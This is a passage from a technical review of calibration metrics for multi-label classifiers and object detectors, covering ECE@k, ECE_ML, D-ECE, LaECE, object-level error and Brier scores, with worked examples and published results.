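Ullah and Zhang avoid most of the negatives by scoring only the k labels with the highest scores for each item. They call the result ECE@k. On Eurlex, a collection of legal documents with 3,956 labels, the classifier Renee had an ECE of 0.05 percentage points over all labels, which suggests almost perfect calibration. Over the top five labels, which make up 0.13 percent of the decisions, it was 9.25 points. (Their formula for ECE@k adds up the errors of the k labels, but the published values must be averages, because one model's ECE falls from 43 to 33 points as k goes from 1 to 5.)

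It is hard to choose k when items differ in how many labels they have. Notes in MIMIC-III have 16 codes on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Henning and colleagues object that a small k leaves out many relevant labels, while a large k brings back the easy negatives. ECE@k also pools the k labels into one set of bins, so errors on different labels can still cancel.

The labels used to compute ECE@k also depend on the detector, because they are the k labels it ranks highest. A detector that gave every label a score near zero and ranked five irrelevant labels first would have an ECE@5 and a Brier score close to zero. ECE@k therefore needs to be reported with a measure such as precision@5, the share of the five top-ranked labels that are correct.

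Recalibration changed the ranking of models on Eurlex. Renee started with a lower ECE@5 than LightXML, another transformer-based classifier (9.3 against 13.3 points), and a lower Brier score on the top five labels (0.190 against 0.197). Ullah and Zhang then recalibrated both models using isotonic regression with cross-validation, which took minutes. Both models' ECE@5 fell below 1 point, and LightXML now had the lower Brier score (0.173 against 0.178), so Renee's initial advantage came from better calibration.

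They conclude that a practitioner can choose a model for its accuracy and leave calibration to isotonic regression. This is sound advice for the shortlist as a whole, but it does not extend to individual labels, because they fit one function for all labels and leave per-label calibration to future work. The remaining errors also can't be used to rank the recalibrated models, because the difference between the errors measured with equal-width and equal-mass bins was about as large as the errors themselves.

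Some training methods can't produce accurate probabilities without a later correction. One such method turns each item into one training example per true label and uses a single softmax over all labels. Ullah and Zhang show that, with unlimited data, a label's score then approaches its probability divided by the sum of all the labels' probabilities. If three labels certainly apply to an item and no others do, each gets a score of one third instead of 1. The labels are still ranked correctly within each item, so precision@k doesn't detect the error.

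### Why grouping by the true label misleads

Another way to remove the influence of the negatives is to compute the ECE only on items to which the label really applies. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) did this for MedFuse, which predicts 25 conditions of intensive-care patients from their records and chest X-rays. The mean ECE was 0.021 over all patients but 0.49 over patients who had the condition. The paper concludes that the usual ECE hides severe miscalibration.

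The second figure does not support that conclusion, because even a calibrated detector can fail a test that groups items by the true answer, as with multi-class detectors. In the training data, 6.3 percent of patients had "other upper respiratory disease". A detector that gave everyone a probability of 0.063 would be calibrated if the test patients had the same base rate. Its error would be 0.937 among patients with the disease and 0.063 among the rest. MedFuse's errors are 0.921 and 0.055. For gastrointestinal haemorrhage, which has a base rate of 7.1 percent, MedFuse's errors are 0.896 and 0.072, again close to what the base rate alone would give.

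These figures do show that MedFuse gives low scores to many patients who have a rare condition, so it fails to distinguish them from patients who don't. Lechuga López and colleagues intend the detector to pass uncertain cases to a doctor, but it can be confidently wrong about these patients and so fail to refer them. The results of their remedies fit this reading. Temperature scaling left the AUROC averaged over different rates of referral at 0.705. Giving rare positives more weight in training raised it to 0.764, although the ordinary ECE worsened from 0.021 to 0.049.

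### Separate bins for yes and no

Henning and colleagues group by the detector's decision instead, which the user can see. Their measure, ECE_ML, works on one label at a time:

1. Split the items into positive predictions, with a score of at least 0.5, and negative predictions.
2. Divide each group into b/2 equal-mass bins. They use b = 10, which gives five bins for each group.
3. Use fewer bins if some would hold fewer than five items. If there are fewer than ten positive predictions, use one bin for the positive predictions and one for the negative ones.
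4. If the detector never predicts the label, divide the negative predictions into all ten bins.

The measure then averages the gaps over the bins of each label, without weights, and averages the results over the C labels:

ECE_ML = (1/C) Σ_c (1/M_c) Σ_m |observed frequency in bin m of label c − mean score in that bin|,

where M_c is the number of bins for label c. In the example with 10,000 items, five bins hold 1,980 negative predictions each and have almost no gap. The other five hold 20 positive predictions each, with an average gap of 0.4. ECE_ML is therefore 0.2, compared with 0.004 for ordinary ECE.

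#### Bin sizes

Equal-width bins also separate high scores from low ones, but for a rare label many of them are nearly empty. Henning and colleagues counted how many of the occupied bins were small:

| Data | Bins | 10 items or fewer | 100 items or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCV1, 2,315 articles | Equal-width | 73% | 82% |
| | ECE_ML | 22% | 42% |
| RCV1, 781,261 articles | Equal-width | 1.3% | 12% |
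| | ECE_ML | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| MIMIC-III, 3,372 notes | Equal-width | 47% | 54% |
| | ECE_ML | 2.9% | 3.7% |

The new bins are fuller in every case, though on the large RCV1 test set even equal-width bins rarely hold ten items or fewer. The low shares for MIMIC-III are less impressive than they look, because the models never predict many of the codes, and each of those codes contributes ten large bins of negative predictions.

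With ordinary equal-mass bins, a label's ECE rose with its frequency on both RCV1 and MIMIC-III, although models usually perform better on frequent labels. ECE_ML showed no such relation on RCV1. On MIMIC-III, ECE_ML was still near zero for many rare codes, either because the codes were easy or because the model never predicted them.

#### Focal loss and other training methods

Henning and colleagues used ECE_ML to compare ways of training on rare labels. Focal loss gives less weight to decisions the model already gets confidently right. The alternatives in the table are ordinary log loss, extra weight for positives in proportion to their rarity, and oversampling, which repeats items with rare labels. Macro F1 measures accuracy by balancing missed labels against false alarms, and it counts every label equally. All values are averages over five training runs, and ECE_ML is in percentage points.

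| Model and training | Macro F1 | ECE_ML | Frequent labels | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCV1: BERT, log loss | 67.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| RCV1: BERT, weighted positives | 67.2 | 14.8 | 6.3 | 13.8 | 20.4 |
| RCV1: BERT, oversampling | 68.7 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| RCV1: BERT, focal loss | 68.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| MIMIC-III: BiomedBERT, log loss | 10.6 | 3.8 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
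| MIMIC-III: BiomedBERT, focal loss | 10.9 | 3.6 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| MIMIC-III: PLM-ICD, log loss | 18.0 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| MIMIC-III: PLM-ICD, focal loss | 20.4 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |

On RCV1, focal loss lowered ECE_ML from 7.8 to 5.4 and slightly improved accuracy. This drop in ECE_ML is much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.7. The models ranked in the same order for every combination of 5, 10 and 20 that Henning and colleagues used as the number of bins and the minimum bin size.

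Focal loss can reduce precision as well as calibration error. On Amazon-670K, a product collection with 670,091 labels, Ullah and Zhang found that it lowered Renee's ECE@5 from 15.5 to 11.3 points but also cut precision@5 from 40 to 29 percent. An asymmetric loss, which treats positives and negatives differently to handle their imbalance, raised the ECE@5 to 27.3 points. In *Towards Calibrated Multi-label Deep Neural Networks*, Cheng and Vasconcelos (2024) propose a strictly proper version of such a loss and report much lower calibration error with no drop in accuracy.

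Henning and colleagues also used two open language models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, to label 5,000 of the RCV1 articles. Without examples, the models had an ECE_ML of 20 to 28 points. With similar labelled articles in the prompt, their ECE_ML fell to between 8.0 and 9.8, still above the 6.7 for BERT with focal loss.

### What the equal weights hide

On MIMIC-III, the ranking of two models depends on how ECE_ML is averaged over labels. PLM-ICD, a model designed for medical coding, is more accurate than BiomedBERT and has lower calibration errors on frequent and medium codes, but its overall ECE_ML is higher, at 5.9 against 3.8. This is because 7,909 of the 8,930 labels are rare codes, on which BiomedBERT has lower error. Giving the three frequency groups equal weight reverses the order, with 9.7 for PLM-ICD and 11.0 for BiomedBERT.

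A detector that never assigned any label, giving each one a score of zero, would have a lower ECE_ML than every model in the table. The gap for each label would be its base rate, so ECE_ML would be about 0.2 points on MIMIC-III and 3.1 on RCV1. ECE_ML is therefore informative only alongside a measure of accuracy, and the column for frequent labels is the relevant one for a hospital that cares about common codes.

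Giving each bin equal weight also makes ECE_ML noisier. If a perfectly calibrated detector gives five items a score of 0.9, the observed frequency among them differs from 0.9 by 0.12 on average. With one positive and one negative bin, that alone adds about 6 points to the label's ECE_ML. The small RCV1 set, where a rare label has four positives on average, seems to show this effect. Its rare labels had an ECE_ML of 13.2 points with focal loss and 11.2 with log loss, compared with 6.3 and 8.3 on the large test set. The models for the small set had slightly less training data, but noise probably accounts for much of the difference, and it was enough to hide the benefit of focal loss seen on the large set.

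Reporting the average gap separately for positive and negative predictions would avoid part of the problem. In the example with 10,000 items, reporting a gap of 0.4 for "yes" and 0 for "no" is more informative than reporting 0.2 for both.

### The cut at 0.5

The split between positive and negative predictions makes ECE_ML jump when scores cross 0.5. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items score 0.49 and the label applies to ten of them, while the other 9,900 correctly score 0. The detector never predicts the label, so the 100 items share a bin with 900 of the items that scored 0, and ECE_ML is 0.004. If the 100 scores rise to 0.51, those items get five bins of their own, and ECE_ML is 0.205.

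Henning and colleagues defend the cut by arguing that if another threshold gave better accuracy, the scores would not be calibrated. This holds when misses and false alarms are equally bad. A doctor for whom missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act on any calibrated score above 1/(1+9) = 0.1, and the cut would put most of the scores that matter to that doctor among the negative predictions. For such cases, Henning and colleagues allow the cut to move to the threshold in use, as long as it is the same for every model in a comparison.

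They treat HiDEC differently. It learns a separate threshold for each label, and they stretch its scores so that each threshold becomes 0.5. For a label with a threshold of 0.3, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.5, so if the original score was calibrated, the new one is 0.2 too high. HiDEC's published ECE_ML, 9.4 points with its own loss function, measures the calibration of the stretched scores and may be a poor guide to that of the original ones.

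### Whether the labels are right

Annotators' mistakes bias all these measures, and annotators often overlook rare labels. If they miss a fifth of the notes to which a code applies, a calibrated detector will look overconfident by 0.18 at a score of 0.9, and recalibrating it on the same labels would make its probabilities worse. Henning and colleagues accept that ECE_ML measures agreement with the recorded labels. That is the right target for a hospital that wants to predict what its coders will write, but a doctor who wants to know what the patient has would first need a sample of notes with more carefully checked codes.

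## Object detectors

A multi-label detector makes one yes/no decision for every item and label, so all such detectors tested on the same data are scored on the same list of outcomes. An object detector may output ten boxes for an image or a thousand, and a matching rule determines whether each box is correct by comparing it with the objects that annotators marked. The set of predictions to score therefore differs between object detectors tested on the same images, and it also changes when a single detector's settings change.

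### Matching boxes to objects

Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, describe the usual rule for classifying predicted boxes as true or false positives. A box is a true positive if it has the right class, overlaps a marked object sufficiently, and has a higher score than any other box that meets both conditions for that object. All other boxes are false positives, even a second accurate box around the same object. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

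Duplicate boxes can make well-calibrated scores look overconfident. Suppose a detector draws five overlapping boxes, each with a score of 0.9, at each of 100 places, and 90 of those places contain an object. Only one box can match each object, so 90 of the 500 boxes, or 18 percent, are true positives. If non-maximum suppression reduces each cluster to one box, 90 of the 100 remaining boxes are true positives, which matches the score of 0.9. A more lenient overlap setting leaves some duplicates, while a stricter one also deletes boxes around real objects that are close together.

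Post-processing can also harm calibration. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that it turned Faster R-CNN's object probabilities from underconfident to overconfident. Gilg and colleagues replace non-maximum suppression with a function that recalibrates each box's score using the score itself and the box's largest overlap with any higher-scoring box. A probable duplicate stays in the output but gets a low probability. Across many detectors, this method gave better calibrated scores than suppression followed by ordinary recalibration.

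The same shift in position lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels is shifted 4 pixels to the left of the true box, its IoU is 0.92. For a box of 10 by 10 pixels, the same shift gives 0.43, which is below the common threshold of 0.5. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies how to detect people in infrared drone images, therefore replaces IoU with a measure that does not depend on object size. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), on three-dimensional detection, matches boxes by the distance between their centres. Calibration errors based on different matching rules are not comparable, because each rule defines a correct detection differently.

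### Detection ECE

Accuracy counts correct negatives, but nobody can list all the empty regions where a detector correctly draws no box. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers et al., 2020) therefore uses precision, the share of output boxes that are true positives. Recall, the share of objects found, would not work because a missed object has no score to calibrate.

Their detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is

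D-ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |precision in bin b − mean score in bin b|,

where n is the number of boxes. If the bins depend only on the score, this is ordinary ECE with precision in place of accuracy. Küppers and colleagues also divide the boxes by the position of their centre and by their width and height, so that errors in different parts of the image cannot cancel. Suppose a detector gives every box a score of 0.8, and precision is 0.9 in the middle of the image and 0.7 near the edges. If each region holds half the boxes, the D-ECE is 0 with score bins alone and 0.1 with separate bins for the two regions. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the error of one detector did grow towards the edges, which is where a pedestrian first appears when stepping into the road.

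The number of bins grows quickly as box properties are added. Küppers and colleagues use 20 bins for the score alone, 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 for the score and two box properties, and 5⁵ = 3,125 for the score and all four properties. They ignore bins with fewer than eight boxes, but a precision estimate from eight boxes is still very noisy.

Histogram binning on the score alone lowered the D-ECE of a Faster R-CNN from 19.2 to 0.9 percentage points when D-ECE was also measured with bins for the score alone. When the measurement added bins for box width and height, the D-ECE after the same recalibration was 5.2 points. Some of that must be noise, but recalibration that also used width and height lowered it to 3.7, so part of the error depended on box size. Küppers and colleagues warn against comparing D-ECEs computed with different numbers of bins or box properties. Many later papers measure D-ECE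 using only the score.

### Localisation-aware ECE

D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the IoU threshold like one that fits perfectly. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, propose a localisation-aware version, LaECE, which compares the score with precision times overlap:

LaECE = (1/K) Σ_c Σ_b (n_cb/n_c) |mean score − precision × mean IoU|.

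The three quantities between the bars refer to the boxes of class c in bin b, and the mean IoU covers only the true positives. Each class has 25 equal-width bins. Averaging over the K classes prevents common classes from dominating.

A detector generally cannot have a D-ECE and a LaECE of zero at the same time. Suppose 100 boxes of one class have a score of 0.8, and 80 of them are true positives with a mean IoU of 0.75. The D-ECE is 0, but precision times mean IoU is 0.6, so the LaECE is 0.2. Lowering the scores to 0.6 would make the D-ECE 0.2 and the LaECE 0. Both can be zero only if every true positive has an IoU of 1 or there are no true positives.

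*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz et al., 2024) shows the conflict on COCO with Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. Cal-DETR is a version of it trained with an extra term for calibration. All errors are in percentage points.

| Version | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| Isotonic regression fitted to matches (1 or 0) | 1.3 | 15.7 |
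| Isotonic regression fitted to overlap | 10.2 | 8.9 |

Each recalibration does best on the measure it was fitted for, and the one fitted to matches raises LaECE above its original value. D-ECE is the better choice for a user who needs the probability that a box is correct. A LaECE-calibrated score of 0.6 could mean that 60 percent of the boxes fit perfectly and the rest are false, or that all of them match with an IoU of 0.6, so it isn't a probability.

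The table also contradicts earlier reports that special training calibrates detectors better than recalibration does. Those comparisons used temperature scaling fitted on images from a different collection than the test set. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on a different collection, the D-ECE was 14.2, worse than with no recalibration. When they fitted it on COCO images, the D-ECE was 1.3. The advantage of recalibration still depends on the test images. On photographs from another source, isotonic regression slightly worsened a variant of LaECE, from 16.4 to 17.2.

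LaECE₀ is a variant of LaECE with no IoU threshold. In each bin, it compares the mean score with the mean IoU of all boxes, counting boxes that match no object as 0. With a threshold of 0.5, ordinary LaECE counts a box with an IoU of 0.48 as 0 and one with an IoU of 0.50 as 0.50.

Kuzucu and colleagues also propose LaACE₀, which puts every box in its own bin and so equals the mean absolute difference between score and IoU. It is easy to interpret, but as with other absolute errors, reporting the expected value does not generally minimize it. If a box has a 60 percent chance of an IoU of 0.8 and otherwise matches no object, its expected IoU is 0.48, but a score of 0.8 gives the lowest expected error.

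### A density-based estimator

*Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) gives a definition of calibration that covers both D-ECE and LaECE. Each box i gets a correctness value zᵢ that depends on its overlap with the matched object. For D-ECE, zᵢ is 1 above the IoU threshold and 0 below it, while for LaECE it is the overlap itself. A detector is calibrated if, for every score s, boxes with that score have a mean correctness of s.

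The paper estimates that mean with a kernel instead of bins, separately for each class, and averages the distance between this estimate and the score over all boxes. The estimate for each box leaves out that box's own outcome. In simulations where the true error was known, this estimator and a 20-bin D-ECE both came close to it with a few thousand boxes. The paper also compares the estimator with a 25-bin LaECE and concludes that it is as accurate as the binned estimators, but no more accurate. Its main advantage is that, like other kernel estimates, it can serve as a training target. However, it compares every pair of boxes, so doubling the number of boxes quadruples the computation.

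Training a detector to reduce calibration error under one definition of correctness can increase the error under the other. Popordanoska and colleagues trained FCOS, a detector that predicts boxes in a single pass, to reduce the overlap version of the error on street scenes. That error fell from 14.4 to 13.1 points, but the D-ECE rose from 13.2 to 17.5.

The IoU threshold can also change which detector looks better calibrated. On the image collection Pascal VOC, they measured these errors with the threshold version, in percentage points:

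| Detector | IoU of at least 0.5 | IoU of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.0 | 28.8 |
| RetinaNet | 8.0 | 17.9 |
| FCOS | 15.8 | 15.6 |

RetinaNet is clearly the best calibrated at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but FCOS is the best at 0.75. Raising the threshold can only lower precision, so FCOS's scores were probably too low overall at 0.5 and too high at 0.75, by similar amounts.

Averaging over several IoU thresholds, as researchers do for detection accuracy, is a poor solution. Kuzucu and colleagues consider a single box with an IoU of 0.60 and a score of s. Its error is 1 − s at a threshold of 0.5, where the box is correct, and s at a threshold of 0.75, where it is wrong, so the average is 0.5 whatever the score. The problem is milder for groups of boxes. If a group's precision is 0.8 at the lower threshold and 0.5 at the higher one, any score between 0.5 and 0.8 that all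 its boxes share gives the same average error of 0.15.

### How the score cut-off changes the result

Most applications discard boxes that score below some cut-off, and the choice of cut-off affects the D-ECE. Suppose 1,000 boxes remain, with an average gap of 0.10 between confidence and precision, so the D-ECE is 0.10. A lower cut-off might keep another 9,000 low-scoring boxes with an average gap of 0.01. If these fall into separate bins from the first 1,000, the D-ECE is (1,000 × 0.10 + 9,000 × 0.01)/10,000 = 0.019. This is about five times smaller, although the scores of the original 1,000 boxes haven't changed.

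Detectors tested on COCO usually keep up to 100 boxes per image, while the average image contains 7.3 objects. Oksuz and colleagues found that one detector, ATSS, output 86.4 boxes per image under this rule. To test the effect of extra boxes, they added one-pixel dummy boxes with a score of 0, up to a total of 500 boxes per image. The localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE) fell as they added more. Average precision, the standard accuracy measure, did not change. It summarises precision at different levels of recall, and the dummy boxes rank below every box that finds an object, so they don't affect precision at those levels.

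*Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) gives all bins equal weight, which reduces the influence of bins with many boxes but adds noise. If 1,000 boxes fill nine bins with a gap of 0.10 each and 9,000 boxes fill a tenth bin with a gap of 0.01, the average gap is 0.091 with equal weights, compared with 0.019 when bins are weighted by their number of boxes.

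Using the same score cut-off for every detector doesn't make the comparison fair, because the ranking can change with the cut-off. Many papers compute D-ECE on boxes with scores above 0.30. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors and found that RS R-CNN had the highest D-ECE at that cut-off but the lowest at 0.70. In another comparison, Cal-DETR beat temperature scaling at 0.30 but lost at every other cut-off.

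They therefore choose a cut-off for each detector on separate data, by minimising the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP). Without an IoU threshold, it is

LRP = (false positives + missed objects + Σ (1 − IoU)) / (false positives + missed objects + true positives),

where the sum covers the true positives. A low cut-off adds false positives and a high one adds missed objects, so the minimum usually lies in between. Oksuz and colleagues found it near 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, which left about six boxes per image for both. These cut-offs make the comparison closer to actual use, but the resulting calibration error still covers only the boxes that remain.

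### Missed objects

Missed objects have no score, so they cannot raise the D-ECE or the LaECE. If a very high score cut-off leaves five boxes, all correct and scored 0.99, the D-ECE is 0.01 even if the detector missed 95 other objects. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) varied the cut-off from 0 to 1 for four transformer-based detectors. Both D-ECE and LaECE₀ were lowest near 1, where almost no boxes were left.

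These detectors output a fixed number of boxes, often several hundred. Park and colleagues show that training gives one box per object a meaningful score and pushes the scores of the other boxes towards zero, even when those boxes fit the object well. A low score can therefore mean either that the detection is uncertain or that another box already represents the object.

Object-level calibration error (OCE) starts from the labelled objects instead of the predicted boxes. For each object, it averages the class probabilities of all sufficiently overlapping boxes that remain after a confidence cut-off, then computes a Brier score summed over the object classes. A missed object scores 1. If the only remaining box on an object gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and the other object classes 0, the score is 0.01. If four duplicates that give the right class only 0.02 also remain, the average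 drops to 0.196 and the score rises to 0.65. The OCE therefore rises if the cut-off is too low, which keeps such duplicates, or too high, which removes every box on some objects. On COCO, the best cut-off was about 0.3 for Cal-DETR and about 0.5 for UP-DETR, a related detector.

OCE is useful for choosing a cut-off but is a poor measure of whether scores match precision. It averages only over real objects, so a confident box on an empty road does not affect it. If a place contains a car 60 percent of the time, OCE includes only the times when the car is there, so a detector gets the best OCE by reporting a score of 1 rather than 0.6. Grouping items by their true class has the same flaw.

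Reporting missed objects separately is safer. Kuzucu and colleagues do this for Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors they tested. After recalibration, it found 77.3 percent of the objects, with a precision of 89.9 percent and a mean IoU of 81.2 percent. Its confidence scores differed from the actual IoU by 19.3 points on average.

### Brier scores on boxes

The ordinary Brier score also works for boxes, with an outcome of 1 for a true positive and 0 for a false positive. Gilg and colleagues give it as one possible objective for fitting a recalibration function. For a fixed set of boxes with fixed matches, it is a proper scoring rule, and it measures calibration and how well the scores separate true positives from false positives. It does not measure missed objects or how closely a matched box fits its object.

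Recalibration can change which box is matched to an object, because the match goes to the highest-scoring box that overlaps it sufficiently. Suppose box A overlaps an object sufficiently 60 percent of the time and box B 90 percent of the time, including every time A does. If B has the higher score, the match probabilities are 0.9 for B and 0 for A. If A has the higher score, they are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. Scores equal to these probabilities are perfectly calibrated in both cases, but their expected Brier scores, averaged over the two boxes, are 0.045 and 0.225. A strictly increasing recalibration function for each class keeps the matches the same because it preserves the order of the boxes. A function that also depends on position or size may change that order.

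The Brier score can mislead when the detector chooses which boxes to output, because it can lower its average by leaving out uncertain boxes or adding obvious negatives. Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes with confidence 0.5, of which 50 match an object, and 100 boxes with confidence 0.9, of which 90 match. The confidences are calibrated, and the Brier score is (25 + 9)/200 = 0.17. Discarding the uncertain boxes improves the score to 0.09, although the detector then misses 50 objects that it had found. Keeping all 200 boxes and adding 800 with confidence 0 in empty places improves it to 0.034. For any box in the output, the expected Brier score is still lowest when the box's confidence equals its probability of matching an object.

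The Brier score can account for missed objects by treating a missing box as a score of 0. Each missed object then adds 1 to the sum of squared errors, which is divided by the number of images, a number the detector cannot change. If a box has match probability q, it adds q(1 − q) on average when the detector outputs it with a score of q, and q on average when the detector leaves it out. Including the box therefore lowers the expected sum by q². A box that contains no object adds nothing if its score is 0.

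In the example, the sum is 34 for the original 200 boxes. Adding the 800 empty boxes leaves it at 34, but removing the uncertain boxes raises it to 59. This reasoning assumes that when a box is removed, no other box matches its object and the other matches stay the same. The new score also mixes calibration with recall, because missed objects contribute 50 of the 59 even though the 100 remaining boxes are still perfectly calibrated.

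## Which measure to trust

ECE and the Brier score, both of which are lower for better forecasts, rank two forecasts for the thousand items in opposite order. Forecasting the base rate of 0.29 for every item gives an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.206, while the detector has an ECE of 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.170.

Which forecast is more useful depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as r false alarms, a user should act on every score above 1/(1 + r). The table shows the net gain from following this rule instead of never acting, measured in false alarms. The last column shows the gain for the detector after recalibration to scores of 0.15, 0.40 and 0.80.

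| A miss is as bad as | Act above | Constant 0.29 | Detector | Recalibrated detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 false alarms | 0.11 | 1,610 | 1,400 | 1,610 |
| 4 false alarms | 0.20 | 450 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 false alarms | 0.33 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 1/2 of a false alarm | 0.67 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1/6 of a false alarm | 0.86 | 0 | −7 | 0 |

The detector does better in the middle rows than in the first and last. In the first row, the user should act on every item, but skips a group that is positive 15 percent of the time because its score of 0.1 is just too low. In the last row, a score of 0.9 leads the user to act on a group that is positive only 80 percent of the time.

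The Brier score averages over all such thresholds. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of t and a miss has a loss of 1 − t, which makes t the right threshold. A negative item with score p has a loss of t at every threshold below p, which averages to p²/2 over all t from 0 to 1. A positive item has a loss of 1 − t at every threshold above p, which averages to (1 − p)²/2. The average loss is therefore half the Brier score. The detector's lower Brier score means it does better on average if all thresholds are equally likely, even though it does worse at thresholds from 0.10 to 0.15 and from 0.80 to 0.90.

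### Ranking recalibration methods by the Brier score

One approach is to rely on proper scoring rules such as the Brier score. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to choosing a recalibration method. It ranks the methods by how much each improves the Brier score on test items.

This works because recalibration uses only the old scores. It cannot separate items that had the same score, so it cannot lower the refinement error. Merging different scores can raise that error, but keeping them distinct leaves it unchanged. If the expected Brier score falls, the calibration error must therefore have fallen by at least as much.

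ECE does not measure the information that merging scores destroys. Suppose histogram binning sorts the thousand items into two bins, one for scores up to 0.5 and one for higher scores. The groups at 0.1 and 0.5 both get a new score of 0.23, and the top group gets 0.80. The ECE falls from 0.07 to 0, but the Brier score rises from 0.170 to 0.177. Berta and colleagues point out that the easiest way to recalibrate any detector is to replace every score with the base rate, which destroys all the information in the scores.

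One comparison of dozens of calibration methods used nearly 2,000 experiments, each with one model and one data set. In each experiment, a method's win rate is the share of other methods it beats. For yes/no detectors, Platt scaling and two close relatives had the highest average win rates. All three fit a logistic curve to the logarithms of the probabilities. For multi-class detectors, structured matrix scaling did best. It lets every class's logit influence every other's but penalises large adjustments.

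Binning methods ranked well by improvement in 15-bin ECE, but their Brier scores were worse than those with no recalibration on the two largest sets of experiments, which used older kinds of models on tabular data. Isotonic regression, which also outputs a step function, did worse than a version that joins the steps with straight lines.

A win rate does not measure the size of the improvements, and recalibration did not always help much. On the largest set, 832 experiments with yes/no detectors, the best method had a win rate of about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for leaving the scores unchanged. On multi-class image classifiers, the best method's win rate was close to 0.95, compared with below 0.2 for unchanged scores. Berta and colleagues ran every method with fixed settings and scored whole probability vectors, so the methods could rank differently for a user who needs only the top class.

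### Why this does not extend to different detectors

Two different detectors usually differ in refinement error, so the one with the lower Brier score is not necessarily better calibrated. Berta and colleagues concede this and limit their argument to recalibrating a single detector.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that comparing Brier scores between outcomes with different base rates can be misleading. Hoessly built one model of osteoporosis and one of smoking from a US health survey, treated their outputs as the true risks and simulated outcomes from them. When he added 0.1 to every osteoporosis risk, the median Brier score was 0.064, compared with 0.168 for the exact smoking risks. The miscalibrated forecasts scored better because only 7 percent of people had osteoporosis, while 26 percent smoked. They were hardly better than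 a constant forecast of 7 percent, which would have scored 0.065.

Even when two datasets have the same base rate, the less accurate forecasts can get the better (lower) Brier score. In another of Hoessly's simulations, the true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and forecasts off by up to 0.2 scored 0.179. When the risks clustered nearer to 0.5, the exact risks scored 0.200. The base rate was 50 percent both times, so the Brier skill score would also favour the less accurate forecasts.

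Anyone who relies on proper scoring rules must also choose which one to use. Hoessly discusses an event with a 10 percent chance. A forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.100, and a forecast of 0.25 has 0.1125, so the forecast that calls the event impossible scores better. Under log loss, 0.25 scores better, because the penalty for a forecast of 0 is infinite if the event happens. A forecast of 0 leads to the wrong decision for users whose threshold for acting is below 0.1, for whom a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. A forecast of 0.25 leads to the wrong decision for users with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.25. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, whereas a doctor screening for a dangerous disease would give more weight to low ones.

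The two parts of the Brier score, calibration error and refinement error, are difficult to compare separately because each is much harder to estimate than the total, as *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) notes.

### The case for measuring calibration itself

An ECE of 0.07 means that the stated probabilities are off by about 7 percentage points on average, but a Brier score of 0.170 can't be read this way. Unlike the Brier score, calibration also guarantees that acting on the scores will never do worse on average than treating all items alike, however the errors are weighted. The recalibrated detector matches or beats the constant forecast in every row of the first table, while the original detector does worse than the constant forecast in two.

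Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers should report a calibration score next to every main result for a language model. People are more likely to act on a wrong answer if it sounds confident, and automated systems use confidence to decide whether to proceed, ask the user or stop. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration results.

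Part of their argument supports refinement rather than calibration. They compare two models that are both right 90 percent of the time and prefer the one whose confidence flags its errors. To flag errors, a model needs lower confidence on wrong answers than on right ones. A model with the same accuracy that always states 90 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would flag no errors.

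### When the true probabilities lose

On a finite sample, a constant forecast can even have a lower expected ECE than the true probabilities. ECE is therefore not truthful as defined in *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts* (Lu, Hartline and colleagues, 2025), which calls a calibration measure truthful if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. This is the same idea as a proper scoring rule, but for a measure that scores a whole sample together.

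In one example, the true probabilities of n items are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One forecaster reports them exactly, and another always says 0.5. With 1,000 items and 15 equal-width bins, the expected ECE is about 0.038 for the exact forecasts and about 0.010 for the constant forecast. The exact forecasts fill all 15 bins, each with its own sampling noise, and ECE adds up the absolute gaps. The constant forecast puts everything in one bin, where most of the noise cancels.

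More data lowers both ECEs, but the ECE of the exact forecasts stays about 3.7 times that of the constant forecast. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, at 0.167 for the exact forecasts and 0.25 for the constant one. A developer who selects models by ECE can therefore choose a less informative one.

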